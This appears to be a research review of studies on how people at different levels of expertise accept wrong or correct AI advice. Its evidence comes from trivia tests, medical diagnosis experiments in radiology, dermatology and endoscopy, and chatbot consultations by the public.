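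When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with AI. With AI, "I don't know" responses, which included blanks, fell from 44% to 3% in the experiment with the largest drop and from 17% to 1% in the one with the smallest. In another of the experiments, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 32%, and got 40% wrong. People with AI answered 11% correctly, declined to answer 2%, and got 87% wrong.

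These results give a rough estimate of f. If the model is always wrong, assisted accuracy is A = (1 − f)b, so 1 − f is 9.2/27.5, or about 0.33. This means people adopted the AI's wrong answer on roughly two-thirds of the questions they would have got right alone. The rate may well have been higher on questions they knew nothing about.

The experiments show how much damage deferring to bad advice can do, but they don't compare people by expertise, because nearly everyone is a novice about the colour of that turtle.

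Small payments made people somewhat more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first of these, people with access to AI consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions when paid this way, compared with 5.4 otherwise, and their accuracy was 17% instead of 10%. This was about half the 33% accuracy of people with the same payments but no AI. Payment did little to restore "I don't know" answers, which stayed at 8% or below in all three experiments when AI was available.

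### Novices who know their limits

The argument assumes that people who doubt themselves will rely on the AI, but they might instead check its output more carefully. Suppose two people use an app to identify a wild mushroom, and the app labels it edible. The beginner knows that she can't tell it from a poisonous lookalike, so she shows it to someone who can. The experienced forager glances at the mushroom, thinks the label is right and cooks it. If the label is wrong, the beginner is safer despite knowing less.

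The event-planning study gives some reason to doubt that people behave like this beginner. Colombatto and colleagues removed a key step from each AI-written plan and warned participants that AI systems can make mistakes. Participants who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. They tended to have started out less confident in their own planning, so self-doubt was evidently not enough to make them check.

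One reason may be that novices who start out unsure lose their self-doubt once they see an answer, and so feel no need to check it. When Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, the advice made people more confident in both themselves and the AI. In the film experiment that measured confidence, average confidence without payments was 76 out of 100 among people with AI and 30 among those without it, even though the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

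The film experiments are more encouraging, since people consulted the AI less and did better when mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so participants may have improved by trusting their own memory more. With enough time, a search engine and a strong reason to be careful, a novice might reject more wrong output than a hurried expert. But the same caution could lead the novice to reject correct answers they couldn't confirm.

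## Rejecting wrong advice in medical diagnosis

Medicine is a better test of expertise than tutoring or trivia because medical training takes years and usually makes people much better at diagnosis. Researchers can also give students, junior doctors and specialists the same scans and the same wrong advice, then compare how often each group still reaches the right answer.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

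The usual reference point is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as AI output. They made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The first several were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before its first error.

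| Readers | Right category, correct suggestion | Right category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | About 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | About 80% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | About 80% | 45.5% |

Wrong AI suggestions misled readers at every level of experience. Very experienced readers chose the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but even they were wrong more than half the time.

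Accuracy with wrong suggestions is (1 − f)b, where f is the acceptance rate for wrong output and b is fallback accuracy, so these figures don't give f directly. A score of 19.8% could come from accepting most of the wrong suggestions, or from rejecting many of them and then choosing another wrong category. The similar scores with correct suggestions don't show which happened, because a correct suggestion gives the answer to readers who could not have found it themselves.

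If all three groups would have been right 80% of the time on their own, f would be about 75% for the inexperienced readers, 69% for the moderately experienced and 43% for the very experienced. The inexperienced readers were probably right less than 80% of the time, so 75% is likely too high. But for them to have accepted wrong suggestions no more often than the very experienced did, they would have had to be right only about 35% of the time on their own, compared with 80% for the very experienced. A skill gap that large is possible on a scale with several categories, but it seems more likely that the inexperienced readers also deferred more.

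Sánchez (2026) appraises this experiment as one of nine main studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Sánchez treats findings from single studies and simulated reading experiments as "signals", which can suggest a hypothesis but don't establish it. Later experiments have tested the same idea with other diseases, and some recorded how people did without AI.

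### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were residents (doctors in specialist training) with six to twelve months of experience in brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists, who specialise in imaging the brain.

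The AI was a commercial product already in use at the clinic that supplied the scans. On ten of the 20 scans, it marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues first showed the readers five sample cases in which the AI was right, partly to build their trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The table covers the places where the AI raised a false alarm, with 30 readings per group in each condition.

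| Readers | Rated clear, without AI | Rated clear, with AI | Follow-up MRI scans recommended, without AI | Follow-up MRI scans recommended, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally likely to rate these places as certainly clear, so differences in their accuracy without AI can't explain why they responded so differently to the false alarms. This makes it a cleaner comparison than the mammography experiment.

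A resident who stopped rating a place as certainly clear had not necessarily accepted the AI's mark, because the next rating was "likely not present". But the residents also recommended more than twice as many follow-up scans, so the false alarms changed what they would have done for the patient. Most of the ratings that rose with AI had started at "certainly not present", so the marks affected more than just the doubtful cases.

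The main weakness is the small number of readers. The residents' fall from 63.3% to 23.3% is a net change of 12 readings among three people, so one unusually trusting resident could account for much of it. The statistical tests compared pairs of readings, which overstates how much independent evidence three people can provide.

The residents also gained from accepting the AI's marks. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the neuroradiologists had missed very few to begin with. The residents seem to have accepted most of the marks, which is consistent with high deference to the AI.

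All the AI's errors in this experiment were false alarms, so readers never had to find an aneurysm it had missed. Many readers assumed that a commercial product would miss very little. The neuroradiologists read scans in 118 seconds with AI instead of 154, so they may have been relying on it to direct their attention. They could reject a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but there would be no mark to show them where the AI had missed an aneurysm. Sánchez reports that in other work, readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer.

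### Students and qualified radiographers

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-ray images, to judge whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Each person received three examinations at random from a set of 21. They answered without help, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's verdict and percentage confidence.

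The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, and its errors occurred naturally.

| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: accuracy before AI | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| AI wrong: accuracy after AI | 49.4% | 64.3% |
| AI right: accuracy before AI | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| AI right: accuracy after AI | 57.3% | 65.2% |

Wrong feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the radiographers' by 4.3. The students lost about 16% of the answers they had right beforehand, and the radiographers lost about 6%. Correct feedback fixed about 23% of the students' wrong answers and 30% of the radiographers'. If these figures are reliable, the radiographers were better at telling correct feedback from wrong, and their smaller losses did not come from ignoring the AI.

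These figures are uncertain, though. Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy across examinations, giving each examination equal weight regardless of how many people saw it. Counting each decision equally gives smaller losses, of 6.4 percentage points for students and 4.1 for radiographers, and removes most of the difference between the groups. The results after wrong feedback are based on 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, so changing one radiographer's decision would shift the radiographers' result by more than two points. The earlier answers were also about single images, while the final ones were about whole examinations, so people may have changed their minds because they had seen more images.

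Differences in accuracy between the students and the radiographers were not statistically significant, but the students reported that the AI's verdict had changed their minds in 32.7% of their responses, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. These figures combine correct and wrong verdicts, so they are evidence that the students deferred more but don't show that they were worse at spotting errors.

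The AI also made its mistakes on the easier X-rays. Before seeing any feedback, participants were right on 62% of the examinations the AI got wrong and 49% of those it got right, the reverse of what Berger and colleagues found. Both groups of participants therefore had an unusually good chance of catching the errors, and might do worse with a system that makes its mistakes on hard cases.

### Two wrong cases in autism

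*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest contrast between novices and experts, but it has the least data. In the study, 21 clinicians read children's medical records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. About half had completed their medical training, and the rest were medical students or trainee doctors. Each person judged four cases, two of them with a tool that underlined behaviour matching the official criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis.

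When the tool was wrong, the trainees were never right, while the fully trained clinicians were right 66.7% of the time. When the tool was right, the trainees were right 68.8% of the time and the fully trained clinicians 56.3%. The researchers report that this difference in pattern was statistically significant and take it as a sign that fully trained clinicians are sceptical of the tool, perhaps too sceptical.

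But the trainees made only four decisions with wrong advice, and the trained clinicians made six. All ten concerned the same two children. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes stating that the child had autism, while the tool suggested otherwise.

| Right decisions on this child | Trainees | Trained clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 3 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
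| With the tool's wrong suggestion | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 |

The trainees did worse with the wrong suggestion, as expected. The trained clinicians did better with it than without it, although a wrong suggestion is unlikely to have helped them. With so few decisions, differences between the clinicians could easily produce both results. The study fits the idea that trainees overrely more, but the 0% is not reliable.

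### Lay people and doctors judging skin

A much larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole, once with AI and once without. The predictions came from a real model, and the researchers picked the photographs so that every participant saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a large language model.

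| What accompanied the prediction | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations helped lay people most when the model was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Without AI, lay people were right about 70% of the time. If that rate was the same for photographs the model got right and those it got wrong, wrong predictions with a written explanation turned about 30% of their right answers into wrong ones, compared with 21% for a prediction alone. Correct predictions fixed about 44% of their wrong answers with the written explanation and 28% without one. With these explanations, people accepted both correct and wrong predictions more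 often, which suggests that the main effect was to make people defer more. Average accuracy still improved, because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong.

One of the model's errors shows how an explanation can mislead someone without training. The model had labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma. A lay person could check that the description roughly fitted the photograph but had no way of knowing how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have.

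The doctors seemed to resist wrong advice. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors benefited from AI assistance whether or not the AI was correct. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

This may be how the doctors avoided being misled, but the comparison with lay people is weak because the two groups did different tasks. The doctors chose up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph from a list of 445 skin diseases. They put the right disease first 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% of the time with it.

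Wrong advice can't lower accuracy much when accuracy is already low. Under the formula for assisted accuracy, it lowers a person's score by f × b. If the doctors' unaided accuracy was also about 11.5% on the cases the AI got wrong, they could have accepted every wrong diagnosis and lost only 11.5 points. This is less than the smallest loss among the lay people, who started at about 70%. So the doctors may have often accepted wrong advice even though their accuracy stayed stable. A better measure would be how often they ranked the AI's wrong diagnosis first when they had not already thought of it.

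Allowing three answers also let an unsure doctor list the AI's diagnosis alongside her own, whereas a lay person had to choose between cancer and a harmless mole. The doctors were generalists, and a dermatologist might have found the task much easier and rejected wrong advice for better reasons.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies are not directly comparable, but they emphasise the contrast between lay people on one task and doctors on another. Comparing the doctors with the 320 medical students who were given the same task is a fairer way to examine the effect of training.

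Zewe reports that the people who deferred most to the AI were those who performed worst without it. This appears to conflict with Berger and colleagues, who found no systematic difference in deference between high and low performers. Part of the explanation could be that people who start with more wrong answers have more chances to switch to a mostly accurate AI's answers.

Both groups of doctors also did worse with wrong advice when they saw it before, rather than after, giving their own answer. The readers in the mammography and aneurysm experiments saw the AI's output from the start, which may have made them easier to mislead.

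### Recognising an error and acting on it

Experts may see that an AI system is wrong and follow it anyway. An experiment on breast imaging separates these two steps. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to score 15 cases on the BI-RADS scale and then recommend a next step, such as a biopsy or another scan. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

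The residents read text reports and saw no images. ChatGPT generated the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an estimate of cancer risk that was presented as an AI's. The estimate was reasonable in one version of the case and wrong by at least 33 percentage points in the other, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

| | Early-stage residents | Advanced residents |
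|---|---|---|
| Right BI-RADS group, good estimate | 57.3% | 88.0% |
| Right BI-RADS group, wrong estimate | 38.7% | 85.3% |
| Right management, good estimate | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Right management, wrong estimate | 45.3% | 89.3% |
| Confidence in a good estimate (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Confidence in a wrong estimate (1 to 5) | 3 | 1 |

Wrong estimates greatly reduced the early-stage residents' accuracy but barely affected the advanced residents. In the cancer cases, early-stage residents chose the right management 92% of the time with a good estimate and 48% with a wrong one.

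The confidence ratings show more directly than accuracy does how well the residents told correct estimates from wrong ones. When the estimate was wrong, the advanced residents' typical rating fell from the top of the scale to the bottom, while the early-stage residents' fell by one point. Both groups noticed a problem, but the advanced residents were much surer which estimates to distrust.

The advanced residents probably found the task easier than reading real images. The reports already described the findings, so nobody had to spot a faint shadow, and the errors in the estimates were large. No one judged the cases without an estimate, so the gap in accuracy combines the harm from wrong estimates with the help from good ones.

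Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that residents given wrong AI estimates still placed 93 cases in the right BI-RADS group. In 19.4% of these, or about 18, the residents nevertheless changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The researchers suggest that the residents were handing over responsibility for the decision.

Most of these cases came from the less experienced group, which makes them weaker evidence that knowledge offers limited protection than they first appear. The advanced residents made only eight management errors in total when the estimate was wrong, so the early-stage residents must account for at least ten of the 18 cases. The early-stage residents had scored only 29 cases correctly, so at least a third of their correct scores were paired with a wrong decision. Some of them may have understood the findings but not known what to do next, and would have chosen badly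 without the AI.

A second figure in the same analysis doesn't fit the published totals. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that the opposite mismatch, a wrong score with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. But when given wrong estimates, the residents got the management right 101 times and the score right 93 times, so a wrong score with the right management must have occurred eight more times than a right score with the wrong management. This casts some doubt on the claim that residents judge findings independently but defer to the estimates when they have to act.

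Experts can also act on AI output that they doubt. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark from the AI, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. A novice who orders the same scan may believe the AI. If the mark is wrong, both have acted on wrong output, but better training would help only the novice.

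In a trial Sánchez describes, wrong model advice misled physicians despite their medical expertise and training in AI literacy. Because the finding concerns physicians, it can't show whether people without medical training would have accepted more of the wrong advice. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

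### Few experts and frequent errors

Most of the advice in these studies was correct, so the number of participants can make the studies look larger than they are. The table counts only the times someone judged a case with wrong AI output. The last column gives the share of cases with wrong output.

| Study | Less experienced group | More experienced group | Where the errors came from | Share wrong |
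|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 324 across all 27 readers | (included in the 324) | Planted by the researchers | 24% |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 | 30 | Commercial software | 50% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 53 | 39 | A weak but real model | 43% |
| Leroy and colleagues | 4 | 6 | A real research tool | 24% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 75 | 75 | Planted by the researchers | 50% |
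| Xu and colleagues | About 1,250 | About 380 | Real models | 17% and 21% |

Less experienced people seem easier to mislead, and the use of simulated AI in some studies probably doesn't fully explain this. The two experiments with planted errors show the largest and best-measured differences, but the aneurysm study found the same pattern with mistakes from software in clinical use. The radiography and autism studies also found this pattern, but their evidence is too weak to add much. The skin study has by far the most data, but its different tasks prevent a fair comparison.

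The size of the difference is much less certain. Very experienced radiologists lost about 35 percentage points of accuracy when the suggestions on mammograms were wrong, while advanced residents, who had less experience, lost about one point on written breast reports. Both experiments used planted errors. How well experts resist wrong advice evidently depends heavily on the task, particularly on whether they can find clear evidence against the advice.

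Frequent AI errors in a study may also make experts look better at rejecting wrong advice than they would be in practice. A specialist who catches two or three obvious mistakes in the first ten cases has good reason to distrust the system afterward. A novice who misses those mistakes learns nothing from them. If a hospital's system were wrong on one scan in a hundred, the specialist would have far fewer chances to become wary.

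## Accepting correct advice in medical diagnosis

Less experienced doctors seem easier to mislead, but the same readiness to follow the AI could help them when it is right. If so, novices would accept correct output more often than experts. The most useful test cases are those where a person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right.

### Second looks at Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that sometimes leads to cancer. Doctors check for early cancer by passing a camera down the throat. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 doctors judge 96 videos of the condition with and without an AI tool that highlights suspicious areas. Four of the doctors were experts in the condition. The 18 non-experts were not novices, since they averaged ten years of practice and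 assessed about 60 such patients a year.

The table counts decisions by whether the AI was right and how the doctor's diagnosis changed with its help.

| Diagnosis without AI → with AI | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: stayed right | 451 | 178 |
| AI right: wrong → right | 70 | 16 |
| AI right: right → wrong | 6 | 5 |
| AI right: stayed wrong | 113 | 41 |
| AI wrong: stayed right | 37 | 13 |
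| AI wrong: wrong → right | 4 | 1 |
| AI wrong: right → wrong | 15 | 5 |
| AI wrong: stayed wrong | 56 | 23 |

Roser and colleagues report that doctors disregarded correct AI output and ended up wrong in 16% of all cases (165 of 1,034). In 154 of these, the doctor started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. In the other 11, the doctor abandoned a right diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. The researchers attribute this to an aversion to algorithms, but the doctors may simply have read the video differently the second time. Doctors also switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in five cases where the AI was wrong, and the AI's output can't explain those changes.

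When the AI output was correct, non-experts were significantly more likely than experts to change a wrong decision to a right one, and significantly less likely to change a right decision to a wrong one (p = 0.042 for each). Both p-values match a single test on the 97 decisions that doctors changed when the AI was right, so they appear to reflect one finding. Non-experts improved their decisions in 70 of 76 changes, and experts in 16 of 21. The difference would not have been significant if one of the experts' five harmful changes had gone the other way.

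That test also leaves out everyone who kept a wrong diagnosis. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, non-experts switched 38% of the time (70 of 183) and experts 28% (16 of 57). This fits with experts accepting correct advice less often, but a gap this size could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, the two groups gave up correct diagnoses about equally often (29% and 28%).

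Before using the AI, experts were only slightly more accurate than novices (71% compared with 68%), and both groups reached about 74% with it. The AI was right 85% of the time, so both would have done better by copying it. In interviews, doctors often couldn't say why they had ignored the AI, except that its output "did not feel right".

The counts also don't fit the stated group sizes. The 752 and 282 decisions work out to exactly 47 per doctor for 16 non-experts and six experts, so the analysis may have grouped two of the doctors differently, which could matter a good deal with so few experts.

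### Emergency doctors and collapsed lungs

A larger study suggests that specialists can be quite willing to act on correct AI output. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, surveyed 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye about 20 chest X-rays. Ten showed a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung and can make it collapse, and five of these were subtle. The doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then viewed the AI's annotation and said whether they would order a more detailed CT scan.

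On the subtle cases, the share of specialists' responses favouring a CT scan rose by 42.6 percentage points, from 12.5% to 55.1%. It rose by 36.1 points for general practitioners and 26.8 for residents. The effect was therefore large among experienced doctors as well as junior ones.

The 42.6 points probably overstate the AI's effect, and they do not measure a gain in diagnostic accuracy. Before the annotation appeared, a doctor counted as wanting a scan only if she was unsure of the diagnosis. A doctor who confidently recognised a pneumothorax and would have ordered a scan anyway was therefore coded as having changed her mind.

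Cırıl and colleagues also report a more useful measure, which counts a case as caught if the doctor initially recognised it or ordered a scan after seeing the AI's output. The last row below is calculated from their counts.

| Subtle cases | General practitioners | Residents | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised without AI | 49.9% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| Caught after AI | 79.7% | 89.5% | 92.1% |
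| Caught after AI, of those not recognised at first | 59% | 75% | 79% |

All three groups gained about 30 points, but the specialists had missed fewer cases to begin with, so they caught a larger share of the ones they had missed. If experts were more reluctant to accept correct output, we would expect them to catch a smaller share.

Ordering a scan is an odd measure of acceptance, though, because a general practitioner who believed the AI and saw no need to confirm its finding would count as having missed the case, while a specialist who doubted it and ordered a scan to check would count as having caught it. The specialists may therefore have been more inclined to verify the AI's output rather than more inclined to believe it. About 30% of the paired answers were also logically inconsistent, and excluding them reduces the overall rise in CT orders from 18.6 points to 5.1. The AI was right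 on every X-ray, so the study can't show whether the specialists would have been equally willing to act on a false alarm.

### Novices learning to read lung scans

People with very little training can be fairly selective about AI output, at least when they can see the evidence behind it. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. The trainees attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether each of 30 lung scans showed cancer. The AI marked the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer, and it was right on 25 of the 30.

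In the first experiment, the researchers randomly varied whether the 336 trainees had AI in the workshop, while judging the scans, both or neither.

| Accuracy on the 30 scans | No AI in the workshop | AI in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| No AI while judging | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| AI while judging | 75.5% | 81.3% |

Among trainees who used AI while judging scans, those who had attended an ordinary workshop agreed with 77% of the AI's correct outputs and 33% of its wrong ones. Those who had also seen AI output in the workshop agreed with 85% of the correct outputs and 35% of the wrong ones. If people accepted correct advice mainly because they knew little, this second, better-prepared group should have accepted less of it than the first. However, they may have learned to read the AI's display as well as the scans.

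He and colleagues also claim that the better-prepared trainees were more likely to reject wrong output, but this result appears only when they set the cutoff for the AI predicting cancer at a probability of 95% rather than 50%. Under that rule, an 80% estimate for a real cancer counts as a wrong prediction of "harmless", and a trainee who follows the estimate and diagnoses cancer counts as having rejected wrong output.

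Trainees who had AI only while judging were more accurate overall than those who never had it, because they raised far fewer false alarms. Worryingly, they also found fewer of the cancers, about 71% compared with 79%.

The second experiment, with 240 new trainees, tested what happens when the AI is taken away. One group had AI for the first 15 scans and agreed with 86% of its correct outputs and 24% of its wrong ones. On the last 15 scans, without AI, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for a group that had never had it. A third group saw only the marked spot and the probability of cancer during the workshop. They judged every scan without AI and were right 82.4% of the time on the last 15.

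The trainees evidently learned something from the AI instead of just copying it. They could compare each prediction with the scan, they knew the AI made mistakes, and the top 3% won a cash prize. Novices with less reason to think about the answer might have been less selective. Neither experiment included experts, so the results can't show whether experts would have accepted more or less of the AI's advice.

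### Does experience predict who benefits?

One large study of professionals challenges the contrast between novices and experts. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a fracture or fluid around the lung, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value on a scale from 0 to 100.

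AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, but neither experience, specialising in the chest, nor having used AI tools before reliably predicted which. Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not consistently benefit more from it.

Many studies could wrongly find that AI helps weaker readers most. Suppose a radiologist misreads an X-ray because she is tired. She will probably do better on her second reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure her skill and her improvement, they will credit the AI with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of X-rays and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same X-rays for both, they found a strong but spurious link between poor performance and benefit.

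This is a serious problem for using years of experience to decide who should get AI assistance. It is less damaging to the two claims about novices, because all the participants were radiologists, with a median of six years of experience, and the study provides little evidence about students or lay people. The study also measured only overall improvement, so a less experienced radiologist who accepts more of both correct and incorrect output could show the same net benefit as a colleague who accepts less.

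The study could also have missed a moderate effect of experience. The researchers used the three background traits together to predict which radiologists would benefit more. Those predicted to benefit more improved by an average of 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. The half of the radiologists who actually benefited most improved by 0.83 points more than the other half.

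The AI's accuracy mattered much more. Predictions within 20 points of the reference value reduced the radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points off increased them by about 17 points. Professional training did not stop the radiologists from following some very bad predictions.

Before this study, a review, *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, had found that less experienced doctors benefited more in some experiments and experienced doctors in others. Later results suggest, but not decisively, that the less experienced benefit more. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, less experienced readers improved the most, although the overall gain, from 75.4% to 78.3%, could have been due to chance. Cırıl and colleagues describe a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved the most. It is unclear whether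 either study guarded against the statistical problem that Yu's team identified.

### Where correct answers get lost

In all these studies, the researchers chose the image that the AI assessed, but a member of the public who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem first. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such consultations work with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a persistent headache, and had to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a comparison group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search.

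The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full descriptions, but people who used the same models did poorly.

| | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.9% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as those of the people with chatbots. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time. People with chatbots did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the comparison group.

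The first loss, of about 26 percentage points, occurred before participants had any correct answer to accept. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Doctors are trained to ask for what patients leave out, but these models often answered without requesting it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a prepared case and what a patient types the "preformulation gap".

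The models themselves caused some of the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at most half as often as the models had mentioned one. The acceptance rate for correct output, the measure used for simpler tasks, was therefore probably no higher than 50%. It may have been lower, since some participants could have named the right condition without the model's help.

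Participants had to choose between competing suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, slightly more than the roughly 34% expected if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. They seem to have had little idea which suggestions to believe.

Part of the gap between models and participants may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants usually listed only one or two conditions. But the scoring can't explain why participants with a chatbot did worse than those without one, since the same rule applied to both groups.

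A much larger experiment supports the idea that models lose information when users lead the conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. Four versions questioned the user before listing possible diagnoses, and the fifth let the user lead. The four that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the fifth, judged against the diagnoses some users had received from clinicians.

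Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the British study mainly to incomplete or misleading information from users. The figures don't support this, because more correct answers were lost after the model had given them than before. Better questions could reduce the earlier losses, but the Fitbit study measured only the accuracy of the chatbot's list, so it can't show whether users would have believed the correct item on it.

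### One answer or a conversation

One of the models in the British study, GPT-4o, can be far more useful when the user has less to do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 34 medical students access to GPT-4o. The students had to enter the complete case with a fixed prompt, and repeat the step if they left anything out. The model then listed five possible diagnoses and estimated how likely each was.

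These students put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students who used only other resources and 71.6% for the model alone. They used the model's top suggestion in 65 of the 73 cases where it was correct (about 89%) and in 8 of the 29 where it was wrong (about 28%).

The students had completed at least two years of medical school, so the interface was not the only reason for their success. In one case, the model usually suggested a childhood form of arthritis for a 20-year-old woman. Two students who had already made the right diagnosis asked the model about the age limit for the childhood disease, then kept their original answer. Someone without medical training would probably not have known to ask. Still, 38% of the students chose the childhood disease after using the model, while only one student had chosen it before.

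Non-tutors in the tutoring experiment agreed with correct labels just as often, after only a short training module. In both experiments, the AI gave a clear answer to a question somebody else had set, and accepting such an answer takes no knowledge. In an open conversation, people have to know which symptoms to mention, recognise the right condition among several and decide what to do about it. A lack of knowledge can therefore make people accept more correct output when they are given a clear answer to a set question, and less in an open conversation. This may also partly explain why novices in biology trials have performed worse than the models they used.

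If this explanation is right, experts should get more correct answers from a chatbot than novices, because they know what to tell it and which suggestion fits. The British study didn't test this because it had no group of doctors. But expertise may not be enough. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

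## Consulting tasks near the limit of what the model can do

Most office work is more varied than reading scans, and a model that does one part of a job well may fail at the next. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) describe the boundary between the tasks a model can and can't do as a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides of it.

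People usually judge what a colleague can do from their work on similar tasks, but this reasoning can fail with a language model. An analyst who writes an excellent market report can almost certainly add up the sales figures in it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that AI systems can summarise vast amounts of text and still miscount the letters in a common word.

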